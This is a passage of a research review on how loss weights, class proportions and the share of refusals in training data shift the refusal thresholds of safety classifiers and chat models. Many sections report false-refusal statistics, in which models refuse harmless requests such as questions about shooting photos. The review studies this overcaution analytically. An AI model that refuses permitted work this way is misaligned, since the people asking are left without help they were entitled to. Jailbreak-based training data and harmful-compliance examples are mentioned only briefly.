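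They trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other, and ran each nine times for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the share of test pictures that a network classified as dogs followed the weights, but by the end the two had no clear relation.

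The networks also came to agree on individual pictures. Byrd and Lipton combined the nine runs for each weighting by majority vote and found that, on average, 82% of the weightings gave a test picture the same label. Among runs that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because majority voting removes some random variation, but changing the weights evidently mattered little more than changing the starting point.

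Byrd and Lipton also tested whether weights matter more when labels are unreliable, since cats and dogs can in principle be told apart. They flipped the labels of 5% of the training pictures in each class. The networks still fitted every label, including the flipped ones, and the weights still had no meaningful effect by the end of training. This is relevant to refusal data, where some labels are bound to be wrong or disputable.

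Removing pictures did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network assigned more test pictures to the other class, and weighting the examples to offset the imbalance didn't correct this. They suggested that discarding examples might be an alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough.

L2 regularization restored part of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not. This is expected, since dropout doesn't penalize large parameters. A different type of image network kept some of the effect even after 1,000 epochs, but lost it when the researchers removed batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals between layers. They had no firm explanation for this.

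The experiment closest to behavioral fine-tuning trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of the weights faded here too, but the models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs. At that point the weights still have a considerable effect, but a developer cannot predict its size from the weights alone, because it can change with each additional epoch.

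*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated much of this work. With weights from 1:128 to 128:1, the share of pictures that the networks classified as dogs had converged by about epoch 230. Vo also compared a small neural network with logistic regression on artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents. A straight line cannot separate the crescents, so the logistic regression misclassified some points, and its final boundary depended on the weights. The neural network separated the crescents, and the weights did not affect its final boundary.

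L2 regularization also looks like an uncertain remedy in Vo's results. It restored some of the effect of weights when there were equal numbers of cats and dogs. But when one class outnumbered the other by up to 16 to 1, weights did not correct the imbalance, with or without it.

### Is it better to discard examples?

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared the two methods on two image and two text datasets. They divided each class into groups, such as toxic comments that mention a religion or ethnicity and toxic comments that do not, and scored each model by its accuracy on its worst group. One method discarded examples until all groups were the same size. The other kept every example but drew more often from small groups, which has the same average effect as giving their examples more weight.

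With careful tuning, the two methods performed almost equally well. Average worst-group accuracy was 78.8% with discarding and 78.4% with frequent drawing, compared with 73.5% for training on the unbalanced data. Among models with weak regularization and no early stopping, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with discarding and 12 points lower with frequent drawing. That put frequent drawing below the tuned models trained without balancing.

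Discarding examples can lower worst-group accuracy, as Idrissi and colleagues found when they balanced the two classes without regard to groups. One of their datasets contains 238,523 ordinary comments and 30,515 toxic ones, so balancing the classes meant discarding about 208,000 ordinary comments. Worst-group accuracy on this dataset fell to 51.2%, compared with 61.3% without balancing and 67.5% when drawing toxic comments more often. They suggest that random discarding can eliminate most of a small group. Contrast examples are often such a group, so a developer who discards harmless examples at random may lose many of those most useful for preventing false refusals.

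### How much weight does a small dataset need?

Loss weights have a lasting effect on models that fall between those too simple to fit their data and those that can fit anything, but the effect is weaker than the size of the weights suggests. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how much weaker it is for last-layer retraining, in which a developer refits only the final layer of a trained network. That layer is a linear classifier on the network's internal features, and it often has too few parameters to fit every example, so the weights retain some influence.

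Their goal was to make the error rates of the two classes equal. The traditional choice is to weight the rarer class by the ratio of the class sizes, *R*, so that a class with a fifth of the examples gets a weight of 4. If π is the rarer class's share of the data and δ is the number of features divided by the number of training examples, the weight that actually equalizes the error rates is

$$\rho = R + (R-1)\,\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

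The second term is close to zero when examples are plentiful, because δ is close to zero, and it disappears when the classes are the same size. Otherwise it adds to the traditional weight, and the amount grows quickly as data becomes scarce. The table applies the formula to a class that makes up 20% of the data.

| Training examples per feature | Weight that equalizes the error rates |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 4 |
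| 50 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 3.3 | 13 |
| 2.5 or fewer | No weight is large enough |

The extra weight may be needed because a classifier with little data partly memorizes its training examples. It can reduce the loss on a heavily weighted example by fitting that example's peculiarities, which doesn't help it recognize new cases of the same class. With five examples per feature, a classifier trained with a weight of 4 will therefore miss more cases of the rare class than the developer intended. A cost ratio calculated from the weight would overstate how strongly the model avoids misses.

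In this setting, weighting the classes works better than discarding examples. Suppose the two classes form round clouds of points whose centers are four standard deviations apart, with 20% of the examples in the rarer class and five examples per feature. The formulas of Stromberg and colleagues then give an error rate of about 5.5% in each class with the right weight, and 9.1% after discarding examples to equalize the class sizes. Both methods balance the errors between the classes, but discarding leaves the classifier with less data. Idrissi and colleagues found discarding safer in long training runs because their networks could fit every training example, which a last layer can't do when it has enough data.

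The formula assumes such round clouds, squared error as the loss, and large numbers of both features and examples. Real networks satisfy these assumptions only roughly, and many of their features are redundant. The researchers applied the formula to photographs of celebrities, 21% of whom had straight hair, counting only the three combinations of features that accounted for 99% of the variation. With 20 training photographs, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 rather than the traditional 3.8, and the larger weight substantially improved accuracy on the class with more errors. With 1,000 photographs, the two weights are almost the same, and neither was the best. The researchers suspected that the training and test photographs differed slightly, or that the network did not generalize well enough.

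### Weights and proportions in safety classifiers

Giving positive examples extra weight had a large effect on at least one recent safety classifier. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) trains a small text network on 75,022 examples, with extra weight on the positive examples of each category of harm. The network caught 48.7% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 16.7% of harmless ones. Without the weights, it caught 26.0% and wrongly flagged 9.0%. The developers warn against treating the lower false-alarm rate as an improvement, because the unweighted model flagged less of everything.

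The weighted version catches 22.7 more of every 100 unsafe texts but wrongly flags 7.7 more of every 100 harmless ones, so whether it is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If half of all texts are unsafe, the weighted version is better when a miss is more than about a third as bad as a false alarm. If only 1 in 100 is unsafe, a miss has to be about 34 times as bad. The comparison used a single random seed, but the difference in misses is large. Theory predicts a change in this direction, and a network this small may be unable to fit all its training data, in which case the weights would keep affecting its results however long it trained.

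*TWGuard* (2026), a study of a classifier adapted to local language use, found a milder effect of class proportions. Versions trained on different mixes performed similarly overall and differed mainly in how they traded misses against false alarms. Proportions closer to those of real traffic helped the model avoid flagging too much, which matters when safe inputs greatly outnumber unsafe ones. The formula predicts this, since moving the training odds toward the deployment odds brings the implied cost ratio closer to 1.

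### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose versions

Alibaba's Qwen team used the effect of proportions to create a new label for Qwen3Guard, its 2025 family of safety classifiers. Most classifiers offer only "safe" and "unsafe". The team wanted to serve customers with different standards, so it added "controversial" for content that some customers would allow and others would not. Existing training data had no such label, so the team had to find the controversial examples itself.

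The developers first observed that doubling the share of safe examples in training made the model more permissive. They trained a strict version and a loose version on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and compared how the two labeled the same content. If the versions agreed, the content was clearly safe or clearly unsafe. If the strict version labeled it "unsafe" and the loose one "safe", the developers labeled it "controversial". They then trained the final classifier on all three labels.

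The theory gives the "controversial" label a fairly exact meaning. Suppose the strict version was trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and the loose one on twice as many safe examples as unsafe. For any content, the loose version's odds of "unsafe" should be half the strict version's. The two versions then label content differently when the strict version's odds are between 1 and 2, a probability between 50% and 67%. In this example, controversial content is content whose label would change if the developers considered a miss half as bad relative to a false alarm.

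Some disagreements may instead arise because the two networks had different random starting points, as happened with about a fifth of the pictures in Byrd and Lipton's experiment. The share should be far smaller for safety classifiers, which are much more accurate than those networks were. Comparing two versions trained with the same proportions would show how many "controversial" labels are due to chance.

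The developers' description of the procedure appears to contain a mistake. They write that the strict version receives more safe data, although they had just found that more safe data makes a model more permissive. They probably swapped the two versions. Qwen's announcement does not resolve this, because it covers how to use the label but not the training proportions. A swap would not affect the finished classifier, since the two versions disagree about the same content whichever one is called strict. It could mislead a developer who followed the description to make a classifier stricter.

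Customers can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), so one trained model offers two operating points. The table shows the developers' F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter version on prompts, before a final round of training on cleaner labels. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe prompts the model catches, and its maximum here is 100.

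| Test set | Trained without "controversial" | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

Switching from strict to loose raises the score by almost 15 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by almost 16 on Aegis. ToxicChat's labelers were more permissive about what counts as unsafe, so no single threshold suits both datasets. A model trained on a mixture of such datasets learns a compromise between their labelers' standards that depends partly on how much each dataset contributes. Choosing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples therefore also involves choosing among those standards.

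### DT-Guard's mix

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, describe another classifier with a middle label. Of its 811,897 training examples, 450,000 are safe, 317,134 are unsafe and 44,763 are borderline, close to the target ratio of 5.5 to 4 to 0.5. To reach that ratio, they selected from about 1.12 million examples that had passed their quality checks.

They identified borderline cases by a different method from Qwen's. A language model relabeled each example, and if its label differed from the original, it labeled the example three more times. If all three labels agreed on a change, human experts checked the new label. If the three disagreed, they marked the example borderline. The borderline label therefore marks content that one model labeled inconsistently, which could be ambiguous or only difficult for that model. Qwen's label depends more directly on the balance between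 misses and false alarms.

Liu and colleagues explain in a single sentence that the mix is meant to provide enough unsafe examples to learn from, enough safe ones to limit false refusals, and some ambiguous ones. These aims are sensible but would justify 6 to 3 to 1 just as well. Liu and colleagues do not derive the mix from a base rate or from how harmful each kind of error is. Their experiments compare seven versions of the model, but none tests a different ratio. The versions differ in whether the training data includes the user's intent, how much of it includes written reasoning, and whether the model gets extra training on difficult cases.

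Without the borderline examples, the mix has 0.70 unsafe examples for every safe one. If 1 in 100 inputs is unsafe in use, the formula implies that a miss is about 70 times as bad as a false alarm. Counting the borderline examples as unsafe raises the figure to 80, and counting them as safe lowers it to 63. If only 1 in 1,000 inputs is unsafe, the figure is about 700. These numbers describe only the initial mix. Later stages of training concentrate on examples that the model got wrong at least once in three attempts, which can change the balance again.

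A difference in operating point may also account for much of DT-Guard's advantage over Qwen3Guard. Liu and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.886 for DT-Guard on ten prompt sets, compared with 0.844 for the Qwen3Guard model of the same size. They state that they used the better of Qwen3Guard's two modes on each set. But they list its OpenAI Moderation score as 0.684, while Qwen3Guard's developers report 0.683 in strict mode and 0.807 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues list 0.616, while the developers report 0.828 in loose mode. Substituting the two loose-mode scores would raise Qwen3Guard's average to about 0.877 and reduce DT-Guard's lead from 0.042 to 0.009.

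## How does the share of refusals in training change what a chat model refuses?

Chat models that see a larger share of refusals in training generally refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, but the size of the effect varies widely. In one recent experiment, an eightfold increase in the ratio of refusals to ordinary answers raised a model's false refusals by 28 percentage points when the refusals were bare apologies, but did not raise them when the refusals consisted of reasons. The length of training and the abilities of the original model also matter, and most experiments changed more than one of these factors at once.

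### Early experiments

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that several popular open models would answer requests for help with crimes. To see how much safety data would fix this, they took 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a dataset with machine-written answers, and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, or 0.5% to 9% of the mix. Most of these examples were harmful requests followed by refusals.

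Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made models substantially safer without significantly reducing their capabilities on standard tests. With larger amounts, the models refused safe questions such as "How can I kill weeds?" The study measured these refusals with only 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, so each prompt accounted for two percentage points of the refusal rate.

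Meta's Llama 2 developers ran a similar experiment in the same year. As they added safety data and kept the helpfulness data fixed, false refusals became more common on borderline prompts but stayed rare on ordinary ones. A shift in the refusal threshold would produce this pattern, because borderline prompts are much closer to the threshold than ordinary ones.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reused some of the 2023 refusals with far fewer ordinary examples. It combined 1,000 ordinary examples with 100, 200 or 500 refusals that included an explanation, so refusals made up 9%, 17% or 33% of the mix. The ordinary examples came from Alpaca, from Dolly (answers by human annotators) or from LIMA (a small, carefully chosen collection). The table gives averages over four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The first figure in each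 cell is the refusal rate on harmful prompts, and the second is the rate on harmless prompts that resemble them.

| Refusals added | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% / 7% | 17% / 7% | 31% / 8% |
| 100 | 83% / 21% | 85% / 14% | 67% / 10% |
| 200 | 88% / 26% | 84% / 16% | 73% / 12% |
| 500 | 91% / 30% | 90% / 15% | 74% / 13% |

The first 100 refusal examples had most of the effect. Adding another 400 raised refusals of harmful prompts by only 5 to 8 points, and on Alpaca it also raised false refusals by 9 points.

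The choice of ordinary data mattered as much as the number of refusals. With the same 500 refusals, models falsely refused 30% of lookalikes when the ordinary answers came from Alpaca and 13% when they came from LIMA. The LIMA models also refused fewer harmful prompts, so they may simply have had a higher threshold for refusing. Answer length may be one reason. Many LIMA answers come from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and are much longer than a refusal, so the same number of refusals makes up a smaller part of the text that the model learns to imitate.

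An and colleagues also tried removing every prompt from the fine-tuning data, leaving only the answers and refusals. A model trained this way can learn how common refusals are and how they are worded, but not which requests call for them. To tell harmful requests from harmless ones, it has to rely on pre-training, the earlier stage in which it learned from a vast amount of text. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model gets the overall odds from the fine-tuning data and the likelihood ratio from pre-training.

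Even so, the models learned to refuse selectively. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on LIMA answers without prompts, refused 38% of harmful prompts when the data contained no refusals and 85% when it contained 500, while false refusals rose from 12% to 29%. This is some of the best evidence that the share of refusals can act as a threshold. The effect was less regular for Mistral-7B in the same experiment. It went from refusing 24% of harmful prompts to 60% with 100 refusals, then fell to 41% with 500.

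### Five Arabic-capable models

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* reports the most extensive search for a good mix, covering 130 training runs. Besides ALLaM and Fanar, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. All five were chat models that already refused many harmful requests. They tested the models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people, and used Qwen3Guard to identify refusals. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 88.7% of a sample of 300 responses, so small differences between runs may not be real.

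In one set of runs, the training data contained only refusals. The training odds are then infinite, and the formula for the implied cost ratio predicts that the model will refuse everything. The models quickly came close to this. After 10 training steps of 32 examples each, ALLaM and Llama refused at least 99.9% of harmless prompts, and Fanar refused 96%. The Qwen models took about 30 steps to pass 80% and refused about 94% or 95% after 100 steps.

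Mixing in helpful answers prevented the collapse. The table lists false refusals first, then refusals of harmful prompts. Each column heading gives the percentage of helpful answers, then the percentage of refusals.

| Model | Before training | 70/30 | 80/20 | 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4% / 86.2% | 28.1% / 94.7% | 25.8% / 94.7% | 17.7% / 92.4% |
| Fanar | 28.8% / 74.7% | 14.9% / 88.2% (at 75/25) | 13.3% / 86.8% | 8.6% / 79.0% |
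| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 35.9% / 95.5% | 34.9% / 96.2% | 26.1% / 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 35.3% / 96.3% | 32.4% / 95.8% | 22.6% / 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 30.6% / 96.0% | 27.8% / 95.8% | 18.8% / 92.0% |

Going from 30% refusals to 5% cuts the odds of refusal in the training data about eightfold. In the four models that had both mixes, this lowered false refusals by 10 to 13 points and refusals of harmful prompts by 2 to 4 points. Both rates fell, as they do when the threshold for refusing rises. The formula cannot predict how far they will fall, because that depends on how many prompts are close to the threshold.

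Whether a smaller share of refusals is an improvement depends on the model. ALLaM made 10.5 fewer false refusals per 100 harmless prompts at 95/5 than at 70/30, and 2.3 more misses per 100 harmful ones. If 1 in 100 requests is harmful, the change is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 450 times as bad as a false refusal. When Fanar went from 75/25 to 95/5, it made 6.3 fewer false refusals and 9.2 more misses, which lowers that threshold to about 68 times. A developer who considers a miss 200 times as bad as a false refusal would therefore do better with the smaller share for ALLaM and the larger one for Fanar.

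These limits count every failure to refuse a harmful prompt as a miss, even when the response was harmless. Reviewers examined 44 of the responses that weren't refusals and judged 25 harmful. The other 19 were partial refusals, confused answers or attempts to steer the user toward something safe.

A threshold shift cannot explain every result in the table. Fanar with every mix, and ALLaM at 95/5, refused fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones than before training. Training made these two models better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Whenever Llama and the Qwen models refused more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless ones.

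Getting models to refuse the last few harmful prompts meant many more false refusals. For ALLaM, Llama and the Qwen models, the best mixed-data runs that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts had false refusal rates between 16.5% and 22.6%. Requiring 95% instead raised these rates by 8 to 23 points.

The results also depended on the script users wrote in. All the refusal training was in Modern Standard Arabic, and its effect carried over only partly to Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B refused 86% of a set of harmful prompts in Standard Arabic but only 23% of the same prompts in Arabizi. Training with 5% refusals raised the Arabizi figure to only 35%, even though the model then refused 93% of the harmful prompts in the main test. The same share of refusals in training can therefore produce very different refusal rates for different groups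 of users.

### Why the Arabic results do not isolate the ratio

The researchers warn against reading their results as the causal effect of the ratio. They did not keep the amount of training equal across mixes, and they have no record of how many examples each mix contained. They also tried six mixes on ALLaM and five on Fanar, but only three on each of the other models.

Five ALLaM runs with a nominal 80/20 mix had false refusal rates from 12.2% to 25.8%, a wider range than the one between the 70/30 and 95/5 mixes. Their data files listed the examples in different orders, but the training software reshuffled them by default, so the order should have made little difference.

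Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the false refusal rates had a standard deviation of less than 0.6 points when the researchers repeated their chosen run for each model with new random seeds. Some unrecorded difference, such as the number of examples, probably affected the 80/20 runs, and it could also have affected the comparison between mixes.

### How long does training last?

The length of training can change refusal rates as much as the mix does. When ALLaM was trained on data with 30% refusals, it refused 39.9% of harmless prompts after 50 steps, 25.2% after 100 and 19.5% after 200. Its refusals of harmful prompts fell from 98.2% to 92.4%. At 200 steps, its refusal rates on both kinds of prompts were nearly the same as those of the model trained on 5% refusals.

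The effect of longer training varied by model. Qwen2.5-3B's false refusals rose from 24.6% at 50 steps to 36.0% at 150, then stayed about the same. Llama's rose from 35.1% to 42.4%, then fell to 37.1%. A developer therefore cannot correct for training length by changing the ratio by a fixed amount.

Training on refusals alone can briefly produce almost the same refusal rates as training mostly on helpful answers. After 10 steps on refusals alone, Qwen2.5-7B refused 18.4% of harmless prompts and 92.0% of harmful ones. When trained on 19 helpful answers for every refusal, the same model refused 18.8% and 92.0%. These rates were stable only with the mixed data. Five more steps on refusals alone raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts to 38.6%.

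The learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model's parameters, also matters. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, with no safety data. This made the models less safe, and a tenfold higher learning rate made the loss of safety much worse on most tasks. The higher rate also tended to improve task performance, so developers have a reason to choose it. A proportion of refusals that preserves safety at one learning rate may be too small at a higher one.

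### What do the refusals say?

Kim and Kim compared explained refusals with reasons alone, using 256 harmful requests, and found that deleting the apology greatly reduced false refusals. They then raised the number of harmful requests to 512, 1,024 and 2,048, keeping the original 1,024 ordinary examples and the rest of the set-up unchanged. This takes refusals from 20% of the mix to 67%, an eightfold increase in the training odds. They repeated the experiment with bare refusals, refusals followed by reasons, and reasons alone. The table gives the share of harmless lookalikes that each model failed to answer properly with 256 and with 2,048 safety examples.

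| Model | Bare refusals | Refusals with reasons | Reasons alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% → 82% | 60% → 66% | 35% → 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% → 57% | 48% → 52% | 24% → 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% → 61% | 52% → 57% | 32% → 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% → 81% | 53% → 63% | 29% → 44% |

For Llama, the extra examples caused many more false refusals when they were bare refusals, but no increase when they gave only reasons. In the other three models, false refusals rose by 12 to 23 points with bare refusals and by 9 to 15 points with reasons alone. Giving reasons without an apology reliably lowers the false refusal rate, but it does not reliably prevent a larger share of refusals in training from raising it.

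The additional bare refusals also did little for safety. With 256 of them, the four models already complied with no more than 5% of the harmful prompts in either test set, so there was little room to improve. Llama's compliance fell by only about two points, while its false refusals rose by 28. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would see a small benefit and miss the increase in false refusals.

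A fixed apology may have this effect because it gives every refusal the same opening. Kim and Kim measured the entropy of Llama's first reply token, which is zero when the model is certain of the token and rises as its probabilities spread over more options. On harmful prompts, entropy was 0.04 after training on apologies with reasons and 1.11 after training on reasons alone. On harmless prompts that resembled them, it was 0.25 and 0.84. Once a model has learned a standard opening, its first token nearly determines whether it refuses, before it has written anything about the request.

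Further tests support this explanation. Starting every set of reasons with "Thank you for asking!" raised Llama's false refusals from 35% to 55%, although the phrase does not express a refusal. Replacing the standard apology with 15 different ones lowered false refusals from 60% to 45%. Response length does not explain the results, because reasons cut to a single sentence were about as long as bare refusals but led to false refusals on only 31% of lookalikes, compared with 54% for bare refusals.

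In another experiment, Kim and Kim added an apology only where the harmful request contained a particular word, such as "steal" or "shoot", which affected about 51 of the 256 safety examples. The model with apologies for "shoot" answered 72% of harmless questions containing the word, compared with 88% for a model with no apologies. For "steal", the figures were 52% and 64%. Apologies attached to one word had less effect on questions containing most of the other words, though each test had only 50 questions.

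A single ratio for the whole dataset may not reflect how often prompts with a particular word are refused. If every training prompt containing "shoot" is refused, the odds of refusal for that word are infinite in the training data, however many ordinary examples the dataset contains. Adding general instructions about email or cooking would hardly change those odds, but adding harmless questions about shooting photographs or goals, with answers, would lower them.

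### When more safety data makes a model less safe

"Safety data" may not consist of refusals. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples in all, drawn at random from one of two public datasets. The table shows how often the resulting models gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts, averaged over seven tasks.

| Model | No safety data | 1% from BeaverTails | 1% from Aegis |
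|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 37.8% |

The same proportion made Llama much less safe with BeaverTails and much safer with the other dataset. The likely reason is that BeaverTails includes helpful answers to harmful requests, which teach the model to comply when it should refuse. In one example, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe response begins to suggest a way.

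Choosing examples more carefully reversed most of the damage. When Zhang and colleagues used classifiers to keep only refusals, spread evenly over types of harm, Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell from 59.2% to 27.9%. Their own method lowered the rate further, to 13.7%. It selects the refusals in the dataset for which the model's internal state differs most from its state for the answer it would give by itself.

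A simpler test shows why this might help. The researchers divided harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, then paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the second group made all three models safer than training on the first. A model that already refuses a request has little to learn from another refusal of it, so two datasets with equal numbers of refusals can have quite different effects.

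They also varied the proportion of safety data while training models on mathematics problems. More data from BeaverTails made the models less safe. A little data from Aegis made them much safer, but adding more sometimes raised the rate of unsafe answers again, perhaps because the examples covered too few kinds of harm. When safety improved, false refusals on XSTest usually increased.

### Is it the number or the share?

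Adding refusals to a fixed set of ordinary examples increases both the number and the share of refusals. It also lengthens training if the number of passes through the data stays the same. The table shows how much the main experiments confound these three changes.

| Experiment | Ordinary examples | Safety examples | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 20,000 | 100 to 2,000 | Up to 9% more training, with a separate choice of stopping point for each mix |
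| An and colleagues | 1,000 | 100 to 500 | Up to 36% more training |
| Kim and Kim | 1,024 | 256 to 2,048 | Up to 2.4 times as much training |
| *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* | Unknown | 5% to 30% of the mix | Possibly the number of examples and the amount of training |

The small Brazilian model from the first section partly avoids this problem. Its developers added general examples while keeping the number of refusal examples fixed, so a change in that number cannot explain why false refusals fell. They may have fallen because refusals made up a smaller share of the training data, but the added examples also gave the model longer training and more practice at ordinary tasks.

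The number of refusals may matter more than their share when a model is learning to refuse at all. About 100 refusals were enough for most of the improvement when they made up 9% of An and colleagues' mix, and a similar number from Aegis had a large effect at only 1% of the mix. The comparison is loose because the second group of models had learned to refuse before the experiment and only needed to retain the ability.

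A better experiment would vary the number and share of refusals separately, for example by training on 200 and on 2,000 refusals, each at shares of 5% and 30%. It still could not hold everything else constant, because a model trained on a larger dataset would either see each example fewer times or train for more steps.

### Do larger models need fewer refusals?

Experiments by An and colleagues give some independent support to the Llama 3 developers' finding that their 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one. After training on Dolly answers and 100 refusals, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 refused 89% of harmful prompts, while the 2-billion-parameter version refused 77%. With 500 refusals, the smaller model reached 86%. With LIMA answers, the smaller model also refused slightly less with 500 refusals (69%) than the larger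 one did with 100 (71%). With Alpaca answers, the smaller model refused more with 500 refusals than the larger one did with 100. The larger model was also pre-trained on about four times as much text, so its size may not be the only reason for its advantage.

False refusals do not consistently fall as models get larger. Kim and Kim trained models of several sizes on the same 256 refusals with reasons. The 3-, 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 failed to answer between 51% and 53% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and the two sizes of Gemma 2 differed by at most one percentage point. Only Llama 3.1 improved with size, from 60% at 8 billion parameters to 48% at 70 billion. When the refusals gave no reasons, however, the larger Llama did worse than the smaller one, at 60% compared with 54%. A larger model may need fewer refusals to become safe, but it can still learn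 from them to refuse harmless requests.

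## Do harmless examples that look harmful move the threshold or sharpen the distinction?

Harmless examples that look harmful can do both. Training a model to answer "Where can I shoot a good photo?" may raise its threshold for refusing, making it more likely to answer every request about shooting, including the dangerous ones. The same training may instead teach the model to notice what the user wants to shoot, so that it refuses fewer harmless requests without answering more harmful ones. In most experiments that can separate the two effects, contrast examples improved the distinction. In one study, though, they only repaired damage that training on refusals had done.

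### Telling the two effects apart

Changing the threshold moves a model along its trade-off curve, so it refuses fewer harmless prompts only if it answers more harmful ones. A sharper distinction gives the model a better curve. Telling these apart requires comparing false refusals at the same refusal rate on harmful prompts. Suppose contrast examples lower a model's refusals of harmless lookalikes from 40% to 20%, and its refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 90%. If raising the original model's threshold until it refused 90% of harmful prompts would also have cut false refusals to 20%, the contrast examples had the same effect as a new threshold. If it would have cut them only to 30%, the other 10 points came from a better curve.

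A developer who can read a refusal probability can make this comparison directly by moving the threshold. Most studies report a single operating point for each model, which is enough if one error rate falls and the other doesn't rise. If the other does rise, the comparison needs an assumption about the shape of the curve relating the two error rates.

Signal detection theory provides a common one, which is that the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves with the same spread. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the theory to the question of when a language model should act. The *sensitivity*, *d*′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in units of their spread. The *criterion*, written λ below, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

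$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR}), \qquad \lambda = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{TPR}) + z(\text{FPR})\right]$$

TPR is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and FPR is the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Moving the threshold changes both *z* values by the same amount, so *d*′ stays the same. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the same two measures for refusals. As its title indicates, a developer's standing instructions to a model mostly affect the criterion.

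López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer other political questions. They added 4,986 harmless prompts to a training set with 32,405 refusals. Each harmless prompt kept the topic of a harmful request but changed its intent. On 1,539 new pairs, false refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. Under the bell-curve assumption, raising the threshold just enough to cause that drop in harmful-prompt refusals would have left false refusals at about 25%. Roughly 8 of the 29 points therefore came from the higher threshold and 21 from a sharper distinction.

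The same program wrote both the harmless counterparts and the harmful prompts in the test, and the model still refused most of the harmful ones. This suggests that the model didn't merely learn to recognize the program's style.

The table repeats this result and applies the same calculation to five more comparisons. One is the effect of training Qwen3-8B on political refusals alone, measured on general safety tests. The other four come from *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. *Self-Mined Hardness* trained Llama-3-8B on safe responses to jailbreaks that had sometimes worked on it, then repeated the training with an equal number of harmless prompts in jailbreak style. Each run used either the hardest half of the jailbreaks or a random half. Except in the second row, the column for harmful prompts counts every response that wasn't harmful, including safe answers.

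| Training data | Harmful prompts refused or handled safely | Harmless lookalikes refused | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political refusals alone | 73.7% → 99.9% | 2.0% → 74.0% | 2.7 → 2.3 |
| Harmless political counterparts added | 91.9% → 87.7% | 32.9% → 4.2% | 1.8 → 2.9 |
| Hardest jailbreaks alone | 88.5% → 97.9% | 22.4% → 83.8% | 2.0 → 1.0 |
| Lookalikes added to hardest jailbreaks | 97.9% → 94.9% | 83.8% → 49.0% | 1.0 → 1.7 |
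| Random jailbreaks alone | 88.5% → 96.9% | 22.4% → 78.6% | 2.0 → 1.1 |
| Lookalikes added to random jailbreaks | 96.9% → 92.1% | 78.6% → 30.0% | 1.1 → 1.9 |

Training on political refusals alone was mostly a change of threshold. False refusals rose by 72 points, but *d*′ fell only a little. (The exact value is uncertain, because *d*′ is very sensitive to rates as close to 100% as 99.9%.)

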